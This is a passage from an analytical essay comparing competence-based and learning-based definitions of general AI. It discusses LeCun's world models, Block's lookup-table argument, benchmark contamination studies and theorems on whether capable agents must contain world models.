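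In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) object, as Sutton does, that models stop learning once people start to use them. They add that even before then, engineers collect the data and choose the training method. They want the machine to make such decisions itself, and their proposal has three parts.

**System A** learns by observation. It finds patterns in what it sees and hears, and learns to predict what comes next. Infants learn the sounds of their native language this way. Newborns can distinguish sounds from many languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get better at those of their own and worse at the rest. But it is hard to separate causes from coincidences by observation alone. A baby who only watches may notice that the light comes on whenever her father enters the room, without knowing that the switch turns it on.

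**System B** learns by action. Children learn to walk mainly by trial and error, and many roll or crawl first, although no adult around them moves that way. Trying things out can reveal causes and produce new solutions, but it takes a great many attempts when many movements are possible.

**System M** is the control system, which decides when to use each kind of learning. It monitors signals such as prediction error, uncertainty and pain, and connects or disconnects the other parts in response. It doesn't handle images or motor commands itself.

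Learning by observation and learning by action make up for each other's weaknesses. A learner that can predict outcomes from what it has observed doesn't have to try every possible movement, and by acting it gets more useful data than it would by waiting for something to happen. For example, a child who turns a toy over to see the back is choosing what data she learns from.

Suppose a household robot tries to open a childproof bottle for the first time. It turns the cap, and the result doesn't match its prediction. Its control system could then have it watch a person open a bottle, try again itself, and replay the successful attempt overnight with its motors off. Dupoux and colleagues compare this last step to sleep. With today's robots, an engineer would have to notice the failures, collect recordings of people opening bottles and train a new version.

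Autonomy is therefore a stronger requirement than continual learning. A system that retrained itself every night on whatever its developer sent would be learning continually, but the developer would still decide what it learned. Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot on the play mat chose what to practise based on its learning progress, so it had part of this autonomy. Dupoux and colleagues want a system to also control its attention, memory, rewards and the choice between watching and acting.

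Dupoux and colleagues describe their proposal as a blueprint, and it has a problem at the start. The control system needs reliable signals from the two learning systems, which can't provide them until they have learned something. Evolution solves this for animals by giving them a brain that is ready to learn. They suggest imitating evolution with an outer process that adjusts the control system and the starting state of the learning systems according to how well each version learns over its lifetime. That could take an enormous amount of computation, since testing 100 versions in each of 1,000 generations would require 100,000 lifetimes of learning.

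The machine's autonomy would also be limited, because Dupoux and colleagues think the basic rules of its control system should be fixed from the start. It would decide what to learn by rules it had not chosen, much as babies are interested in faces without choosing to be.

### How much text leaves out

LeCun's case against language models depends partly on the claim that people never write down most of their common sense. A recipe may call for squeezing a tomato gently, for example, without specifying how much force to use. He argued in 2022 that models trained on text have only shallow common sense because they have no direct experience of what the words describe.

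*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum review of his paper, notes that he also argues from the amount of data in video. In talks he has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 100 trillion bytes through her eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But a large amount of data may contain little useful information. An hour of staring at the ceiling supplies as many bytes as an hour in a workshop, and JEPA itself works by discarding most of the detail. People who are blind from birth never receive this visual data, and they are no less intelligent. Their example is evidence against the need for vision, but not against the need for physical experience, because they still have touch and movement.

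Text also contains more about the physical world than the argument suggests. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a network that predicts the next word may also learn to predict events. In 2023 Google researchers took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further to output the movements of a robot arm. When someone told this system, RT-2, to pick up the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur. Its knowledge of extinction came from the web, but it had learned to move the arm by training on recordings of robots. Knowledge from text can therefore help a robot choose what to do, but LeCun still has a good argument about how the robot learns to do it.

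Many current models also train on pictures and video, so an argument about text alone no longer applies to them. LeCun separately objects to the method, because a language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but no one can list every possible next frame of a video. This makes it very difficult to predict exact pixels, though a robot may not need them.

### Acting without explicit prediction

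A system can also act skilfully without explicitly predicting what will happen next. A commenter on the forum review cites programs that mastered the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 by learning which actions to take, with no separate model for predicting the results. LeCun's own design allows for this in its fast mode, but its fast reactions are copied from plans the machine made earlier, while the game programs learned theirs directly through practice. The programs are weaker evidence against the further claim that a machine needs explicit prediction to cope quickly with something new, because they needed thousands of years of practice, which would be impossible in a real kitchen.

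It is also hard to say which systems lack a world model. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, distinguishes explicit models, which a system can run forward to compare plans, from implicit ones, in which the knowledge is spread through a network that does other things. Agents that can reach a wide enough range of goals must, according to one theorem, contain some kind of world model. If implicit models count, LeCun's requirement excludes far fewer systems than he intends.

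Learned simulators also challenge LeCun's view. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that generates images, three-dimensional scenes and up to a minute of video, and the company wants such models to help robots plan. The model predicts explicitly, as Craik's idea requires, but it produces the pixels that LeCun thinks a machine should ignore. Assran and colleagues object that researchers often judge these simulators by how realistic the video looks, although a robot needs to predict physical outcomes, such as whether a cup will tip over. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same robot and tasks. V-JEPA 2 is faster, but faster computers could make that advantage less important.

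### The evidence from infants and animals

Infants seem to learn a good deal by watching. They look surprised when an object appears to pass through a wall, and by about nine months they expect unsupported things to fall. This fits LeCun's account, but some of it may be core knowledge that infants start with. Even newborns are also active, turning towards faces and voices. In 2022 LeCun emphasised observation and wanted to minimise risky trial and error. The 2026 proposal gives action and observation equal weight, which fits the evidence better.

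The comparison with infants also shows how far current systems have to go. A child who is awake for eleven hours a day has had about 16,000 hours of experience by the age of four. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than sixty times as much video and learned to move cups and boxes. The comparison is a little unfair, because V-JEPA 2 had no eyes to direct, no hands during most of its training and no evolutionary head start, but supporters of this approach can't yet claim that it learns as efficiently as a child. As with the developmental view, evidence that infants learn this way would not show that every intelligent machine has to.

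### A definition or a prediction

LeCun mostly predicts which designs will succeed. He presents his architecture as a path to intelligent machines and gives technical reasons why he thinks larger language models won't lead to them. The definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence that he later signed does not require a world model. His company's chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, doesn't want to use the term AGI and says the company is not chasing labels, according to 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

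In places, though, LeCun makes the stronger claim that representing the world at several levels of abstraction "is essential to intelligent behavior". This is much more interesting as a prediction than as part of a definition of intelligence, because only a prediction could be refuted by test results. As part of a definition, it would also imply that a machine that ran a farm and repaired its own tractor was not intelligent if it lacked these levels of representation, which few people would accept.

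Some of LeCun's predictions already look weak. In 2022 he wrote that the models of the time could do only very limited reasoning and that scaling them up would not be enough. GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics count against his "dead end" claim, as they do against Sutton's, though they don't show that scaling alone was enough. LeCun can reply that mathematics consists of symbols, which suit language models, and that the physical world is the proper test of his view. This reply is reasonable, and it narrows his claim to machines that have to deal with physical things.

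Dupoux and colleagues come closer to a standard for intelligence when they call autonomous learning a core capability. This criterion does not depend on whether LeCun is right about JEPA, his proposed architecture. Suppose a robot entered an unfamiliar kitchen, decided for itself what to watch and practise, and soon learned to cook there without a separate predictor. Its success would be evidence against LeCun's architecture, but the robot would have the autonomy that he, Dupoux and Malik call for.

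## Whether it matters how a system came by its competence

Supporters of competence definitions and supporters of learning definitions disagree about whether a robot that taught itself to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen differs in any important way from one that left the factory already able to cook the same dinner. The self-taught robot would impress anyone who defines intelligence by learning.

### The fixed expert and the fast learner

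Two imaginary systems illustrate the disagreement. The fixed expert does a thousand jobs, from tax accounting to translation, better than most people who do them for a living. It can use what a client tells it during a job, but it retains nothing new afterwards. The fast learner starts with few skills but can master any job in the time a person needs, perhaps a few weeks for call-centre work and several years for medicine.

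| Definition | Fixed expert | Fast learner on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI, if it works autonomously and its jobs make up most economically valuable work | Not AGI |
| Nilsson's employment test | High score | Very low score |
| Morris and colleagues | AGI only if skills that last for one job count as new skills | Not AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI, because it scores zero for memory storage | Not AGI, because it lacks knowledge and mathematics |
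| ARC Prize | AGI only if it can also learn new skills as efficiently as people | AGI |
| Pei Wang | Not intelligent, because its abilities are fixed | Intelligent |

Some of these answers would change over time. After enough years of study, the fast learner could satisfy the Charter too, and it would do so sooner if many copies each learned a different job and shared the results. The fixed expert would gradually fall behind. For example, one released in 1980 might have been an excellent typesetter but could never have learned web design.

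Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes the learning side's case against systems like the fixed expert. He grants that large models cover a huge range of tasks, but calls this "broader narrow intelligence" because people still have to adapt the models by writing prompts and choosing training settings. The need for prompts is weak evidence of dependence, since managers also have to brief their staff. The need for retraining is better evidence, because an employee who needed help from her employer's engineers for every new kind of work would not be very adaptable.

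### Block's lookup table

The best-known argument that competence is not enough for intelligence comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues against the view that intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to anything a person might say. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

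1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A huge team could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could converse by using the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one and types its next sentence. After the judge answers, it looks for conversations that start with those three sentences, and so on.
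4. The machine would therefore reply sensibly to anything a judge could type in the hour.
5. It would not be intelligent. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies.

He concludes that a system can have the capacity without being intelligent, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The fifth premise is the most controversial, and Block supports it with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into the other game, so they are playing each other. He seems to be a genius, but his play is no evidence of his own ability, and Block thinks the same is true of the machine's replies. One objection is that every computer program would then only echo its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems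 would work out its own replies, whereas the programmers had already thought of every pun in the table.

The table would be too large to build. If a judge could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, the table would need replies to 10 openings, 100 sequences of two remarks and 1,000 of three. Block estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that this doesn't matter, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

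The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts this as a matter of logic but asks what a real machine could do. He adds to the definition the condition that the system must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He then generously raises an estimate of how much information the universe can hold from 10^120 bits to 10^200. Since each bit of conversation doubles the number of possibilities, a table that size could cover only about 670 bits, which is roughly 140 words of English or less than a minute of speech.

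Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduces the limit to about 27 seconds by counting only storage close enough for a signal to arrive during the test. At a realistic storage density, a machine with a one-mile radius would run out of storage in less than six seconds.

Any real machine that converses sensibly for an hour must therefore compress, using patterns that cover many cases instead of storing each one. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below a million would need a trillion entries, but the method children learn for adding them takes only a few lines to write down. This is a strong argument against the claim that a chatbot only looks up its answers. It doesn't show how widely a particular machine's patterns apply, since a method can save a lot of storage and still fail on unusual cases.

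Block had anticipated a condition like Shieber's, and objected that it concedes his point because it concerns what happens inside the machine. He is right that a definition with this condition depends on the machine's internal workings. But Shieber shows that, for any machine that could exist, a judge can check the condition from outside by talking to the machine for long enough.

Another philosopher, Hanoch Ben-Yami, argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. For example, it might be unable to discuss this morning's news. Block had already answered that an intelligent castaway could not discuss the news either, and that the programmers could make the machine imitate one.

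Block's argument supports learning definitions less than it may seem to. A judge could spend part of the hour teaching the machine a new card game, and the table would already contain sensible moves, so the machine would also pass any test of learning that fitted into the hour. Block also allows that Martians who thought very differently from us could be intelligent. He rules out one way of producing behaviour but does not require a system to keep learning, so an expert machine that no longer learned but worked out its answers could still be intelligent on his view. People who prefer to define AGI by capabilities rather than processes can accept that the table would be an AGI if it could exist.

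### Learning as a definition and as evidence

The requirement that a general system be able to learn can rest on two different claims. The definitional claim is that learning is part of intelligence, so a system that cannot learn is not intelligent, however well it performs. The evidential claim is that a system is more likely to cope with untested tasks if it learned its skills efficiently or can still learn.

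Suppose two candidates score 95% on a translation exam. One has studied the language for years, and the other memorised a stolen answer sheet. An employer has good reason to ask how they got their marks, because only the first is likely to translate new letters well. But if the second somehow translated every letter perfectly for the next thirty years, the employer would no longer have a reason to care about the answer sheet. Someone who still denied that the second candidate understood the language would be making the definitional claim.

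A competence theorist can accept that a system's history is evidence of what it can do and still define general intelligence by competence. Testers can observe only a small part of what a system can do, and its history helps her estimate the rest. Morris and colleagues' learning requirement also has a practical basis.

No test could refute the definitional claim, so its defenders have to rely on cases like Block's and on how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent". The evidential claim makes predictions, and researchers have tested some of them.

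### Leaked and altered tests

Shieber also calculates how strongly a set of tests can support a claim of general ability. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. If a judge picks 1,000 of these conversations at random, the chance that the machine replies sensibly in three quarters of them is less than one in 10^27. A published benchmark is not a random sample of this kind, and its questions are often available to anyone who collects training data.

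*CoEval* (2026) describes a small-scale version of Block's table. Researchers trained a very small language model to memorise 200 public science questions. It then got all of them right, while the much more capable GPT-4o-mini got 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini 81%. Memorisation had reversed the ranking on the public questions, although the small model clearly had some real ability too.

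Leaks also happen without an experimenter causing them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four publicly available models that had only been pre-trained. Researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with the correct answer, when neither was in its context. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek's model did this for 9% of the problems.

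The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. Baidu's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, dropping it from first to last among the four, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorised. But it misses questions that a model saw in training and cannot recite exactly.

Altering a familiar test is another way to check. A benchmark called MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, for example by insisting on lower-case filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. Both models still kept about four fifths of their original scores, far more than a lookup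 table would have.

One of Kimi's answers is harder to explain without assuming that it had seen the hidden marking program. A task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach but did not specify how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers prompted Kimi to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges for all four voices, which only the marking program contained.

Newer questions provide a third check, with mixed results. In *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), 16 models solved 3.5% fewer data-science problems on average when the source question dated from after June 2024. The drop is small, but only 96 problems were that new, and some of the models are recent enough to have trained on them. *AssayBench* (2026) tests predictions about biological experiments. Models did worse on the newest experiments, and the pattern suggested that they had memorized some of the widely cited older ones. The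 leading models still outperformed other methods on the new data, so their advantage probably did not come from memory alone.

### A study of reworked questions

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that pose the same problem in different words, which text matching misses. They found at least one equivalent for 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces and for all of those in another, MBPP. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

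They then measured how much such examples help. They took 250 reasoning problems from the MuSR benchmark, which had no equivalents in the Olmo data they searched, and wrote four reworked versions of each problem in half of the set. Each model trained on 10,000 examples, including the 500 reworked problems, while a comparison copy trained only on ordinary examples. Four equivalents of a problem per 10,000 examples is a realistic rate, because the researchers estimated the same rate for MBPP problems in Olmo's own data.

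| Model | Gain on problems with reworked versions in training | Gain on the other half of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The most important result is in the last column, where the models improved on problems they had never practised in any form. They had therefore not simply memorised answers. But they had practised that benchmark's kind of problem, so the gains fit Chollet's argument that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more practice. Holding back some of a benchmark's questions therefore isn't enough to show that a skill is general.

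Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" because the gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. Their evidence for that is weaker, because Olmo scored barely above chance on the benchmark they compared with MuSR, and a little extra skill would probably not have raised its score. In another experiment, training on reworked MBPP problems transferred substantially to HumanEval, raising Olmo's score from 55% to 67%. All these models were also small by 2026 standards.

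The researchers warn against using their results to dismiss what language models can do. They also acknowledge that a developer could try to include every common task in training, so that few tasks would be new to the model. This model would be the fixed expert, and its shallow generalisation would do little harm on work that resembled its training. How much that weakness mattered would depend on how often users needed anything else.

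### Uneven ability

Davis's warning against assuming that a machine can do related tasks applies even when the tasks are very similar. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), researchers taught models a set of facts until they could recall more than 95% of them. The models could then answer at least 93% of questions that required combining two facts about the same thing, such as which paper has a certain author and a certain topic. But they could answer only 5% of questions that required using one fact to reach another, such as naming the employer of a paper's author. A person who knew the facts would probably find both kinds of question easy.

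Performance on practical work can be uneven too. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems about materials, reports scores from 32% to 65% across neighbouring fields. *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on the software used to train and run language models, and all eight did worse at long tasks involving a whole codebase than at writing short routines for a chip. These results are weaker evidence of a gap specific to machines, because human specialists also know some fields better than others and find long projects harder. A fair comparison would give people the same tasks.

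### What a score permits one to infer

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each step of an argument from a benchmark result may not add up to good evidence for its conclusion. For example, a buyer may reason that a model can reason about law because it passed a legal benchmark, and that her firm can therefore safely use it with a lawyer checking its work.

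In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant documents come with the question. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Both results could be true even if a fifth of the finished memos left out a decisive case. The benchmark didn't test whether the model could find cases, and the lawyers were looking for false citations, not missing ones.

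Reynolds applies the same reasoning to AGI. If a system passes tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning, it may be generally capable. Or it may do well only when tasks are short, resemble its training and come with all the information it needs. Both explanations fit the scores, and adding a fifth subject with the same kind of test would not distinguish between them. Testers have to change the conditions they suspect the system depends on, for example by making tasks last for weeks.

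An unchanged average is not enough either. He cites a study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points, but gains on some offset losses on others, so the average typically moved by less than one point. Some of the movement on individual questions may have been random variation between runs.

His argument is a better objection to careless claims of competence than to definitions based on competence. A firm can avoid the long chain of inference by testing the finished product on a sample of the firm's own work, whatever the model's general ability. Showing that a system is AGI is harder, because a sample from one firm or profession would not be enough. The fixed expert's makers would need to test it on new tasks from jobs across the economy, under realistic conditions.

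### Fast learning in one field

Tests of learning have the same weakness. Suppose a system learns twenty unfamiliar board games as quickly as a person. It may be able to learn anything, or it may be good only at tasks with clear rules and immediate feedback. Learning a twenty-first board game would fit both explanations. Nursing would be a better test, because a nurse may not find out for months, or ever, whether a decision was right.

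Training can also produce expertise in one field without much breadth. *FrontierMat* adapted a fairly small model to materials science and raised its score from 36.7% to 55.4%, which is not significantly different from GPT-6 Astra's 53.7%. The similar scores do not show that the small model matched Astra in general ability. Its improvement shows that it could learn materials science with its developers' help, but is little evidence of how it would learn to teach French.

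Supporters of the fast learner therefore need a varied list of tasks as much as supporters of the fixed expert do, and they face the same arguments over what to include. Their tests also take longer. Checking whether a system can already do a lawyer's work might take a few weeks, but checking whether it can learn the work in the time a person needs could take years.

A direct comparison would use systems that score equally on familiar benchmarks but learn at different speeds. Testers would give each system jobs that did not exist when its training ended, with the same instructions and enough time to learn. If the faster learners did much better, that would support the evidential claim. If fixed systems did equally well, and kept doing so for years without retraining, a competence theorist could reasonably ignore how they got their skills.

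Testers could also check whether systems that learn quickly in one field learn quickly in unrelated ones too. A strong correlation would suggest that learning is one broad ability, which would make a learning definition much easier to test. A weak correlation would suggest that learning is a collection of separate abilities, which testers would have to sample as widely as they sample jobs.

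## Whether competent systems already contain world models

Competence definitions and learning definitions would conflict less if no system could be broadly competent without a world model. LeCun treats such a model as the core of intelligence, so many of the systems that passed a wide enough test of competence would then also meet his standard, whatever their designers intended.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, because a robot with good sensors can look at a chair and steer around it without predicting anything. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical proof to try to settle whether competent systems contain world models. Zhu points out that people use the term "world model" loosely, for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. In the proof, it means a set of estimates,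 each with a limited error, of how likely an action is to lead from one state to another.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a well-known forerunner of this idea, a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat that controls the temperature of a room.

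Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed pairing of states with actions as a model, but it could assign the same action to every state. A heater that is always on might keep a greenhouse above freezing all winter, and it would count as a model of the greenhouse despite containing no information about it.

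### How to recover a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues assume a simple environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows the current state. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular result never changes. For example, if a robot works in a building where a push opens a sticking door 70% of the time, 0.7 is one of the environment's transition probabilities. A complete world model would contain a transition probability for every combination of state, action and result.

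A goal specifies a state to reach or an action to take, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot chooses whichever is more likely to succeed.

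For every goal up to a depth of *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

A tester can then find out what the robot's behaviour implies about the door without looking inside the robot. She tells it to try the door ten times and gives it two alternative goals, having the door open at most *k* times or having it open more than *k* times. The robot must commit to one with its first action, for example by pushing to choose "at most *k*" or stepping back to choose "more than *k*". She repeats the test with higher values of *k* until the robot changes its choice.

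| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A perfect robot switches when *k* is 7. The procedure subtracts a half from this and divides by the number of attempts, giving an estimate of 6.5 ÷ 10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. The tester can reconstruct all the probabilities by doing the same for every action in every state.

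An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. It could not switch at 5, because its chance of success would then be far less than half the best available.

Richens and colleagues prove that, for a true probability *p*, the error is never more than

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten attempts at the door make a goal of depth 21, since the first action takes one step and each attempt takes two. For a perfect agent, the formula limits the error to about 0.14 at this depth and about 0.05 at depth 201, or 100 attempts. At depth 201, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has the same limit as a perfect agent at depth 21. Competence at long goals can therefore reveal an accurate model even when the agent often fails.

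The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door handle comes off once in a thousand pushes, the error limit at depth 21 is 0.01, ten times the true probability. A robot could satisfy the theorem without knowing that the handle ever comes off.

### Agents that don't need a model

The result does not apply to an agent with only immediate goals. If the robot has to open the door with its next action, it needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling. It would make the same choice whether the chances of success were 70% and 10% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relates this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem, because a constant response can be enough for immediate control but fails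 when a task requires several coordinated steps.

Some long goals don't require a model either. A robot that has to get through the door eventually, with no deadline, can keep pushing until it opens, and it will always succeed without learning anything about the odds. The theorem depends on goals that make the agent bet on how often something will happen. Brooks could fairly reply that few real tasks require more than seven openings out of ten, but many require a choice between uncertain plans, as the maintenance robot's does. An agent that chooses well in enough of these tasks must have some information about the odds.

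For each transition probability, the proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at every possible goal. This makes the result more widely applicable but less surprising, since an agent that bets well on how often a door opens obviously has information about how often it opens.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies regardless of how the agent came to behave as it does. It would still apply if an engineer had measured every probability and programmed the robot's responses by hand. It would also apply to Block's lookup table if the table listed a good action for every goal and history. The table would "contain" a world model in the sense that a tester could work out the probabilities from its entries, though it never learned or predicted anything. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that competent systems acquire their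 models autonomously.

The result also does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They still conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and that this removes a major reason for trying to avoid learning a model. Their conclusion is right about the information an agent must have, but it is less persuasive as an argument for LeCun's kind of architecture, because a network may learn the same information without a separate component for prediction.

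Their experiments test the recovery procedure, using a simplified version of it. The environment had 20 states and five actions, with at most five possible results for each action. Agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and the researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

| Agent's experience | Maximum goal depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
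|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much more when the agent had more experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's bound, but the procedure still worked well. This is encouraging for using it on real agents, which also fail unpredictably. However, the agents already had explicit world models and calculated their answers from them. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it provides no evidence that agents built without a model develop one.

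### Later versions of the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below a half. An agent with a δ of a half could toss a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also extends the result to environments that the agent cannot fully see. Cifuentes points out that, in this version, an agent that can't tell any state from any other could still satisfy the theorem by making the right bet and then moving at random, without ever knowing whether it had reached its goal. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it would not need to know the underlying world.

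Nayebi requires only good average performance on the test goals, which is more realistic than limiting the worst failure. He also shows that a tester can use these goals to recover the chance that the door opens if the robot pushes it, but that she generally can't tell whether a door that stayed shut when pushed would have opened if the robot had pulled instead.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, if goals can have unlimited depth, any imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and goal will break the original bound on some sufficiently complex goal. They propose certifying the agent's world model one transition at a time. An online shopping agent, for example, may predict exactly what happens when it submits an order but have a completely wrong model of the returns page. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an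 agent's model of a familiar environment but cannot discover how an unfamiliar one works.

These results strongly support the claim that competence at long, uncertain tasks requires information about the effects of actions, but they are only weak evidence that any present system has a complete world model, because real systems are competent only at some goals.

### Othello-GPT

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a network, as Kenneth Li and his colleagues did in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with a network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network was trained only on lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the network's size as 25 million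 weights, tiny by current standards, and reports that more than 99% of the moves it predicted were legal.

It might have managed this by memorising which moves tend to follow which. To find out, Li and his colleagues trained probes. A probe is a small program that learns to work out a fact, such as which colour is on a square, from activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads a game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurement with a probe that identified squares as black, white or empty with 89% accuracy.

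A powerful probe might calculate the board itself from a record of the moves. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, is much less able to do this. It reached only about 75% accuracy when trained to classify discs as black or white, but 99% when trained to classify them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had recorded the board in terms of "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white.

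Information in a network may have no effect on what it does. As *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains, Li and his colleagues therefore adjusted the network's activations until the probes indicated a slightly different board position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. This is much better evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the information about the board affects the network's moves.

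### Good predictions without the underlying law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts well also relies on the right model when it learns something new. Their main example was planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of orbits very accurately without knowing the law of gravity that explains them. Isaac Newton later found that law, which also applies to much else.

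The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and converted the positions of the sun and planets into about 20 billion tokens. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had never seen.

They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's.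 One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which has no physical meaning. When the search was run on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

That comparison favours the model that received the masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network may have lacked some of the information it needed. Missing information is less likely to explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, since the network could have worked that out from the positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) still describes the reason for the network's failure as unclear. Earlier work had recovered the law of gravity from a different kind of network with Newton's laws of motion built in, so some networks can find it with enough help.

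Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks of their own. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a small sample of games with these labels. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT, already trained to predict legal moves, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A network without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict legal moves had not helped. In each of four other types of network, the earlier training raised the first score but lowered the second.

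When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recorded enough of the board to do the task it had been trained on. This fits Nayebi's remark that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish between things when its goals never depend on the difference. This matters in practice because networks that scored better on the labelling test were better at learning other facts about the board, such as which player had more discs.

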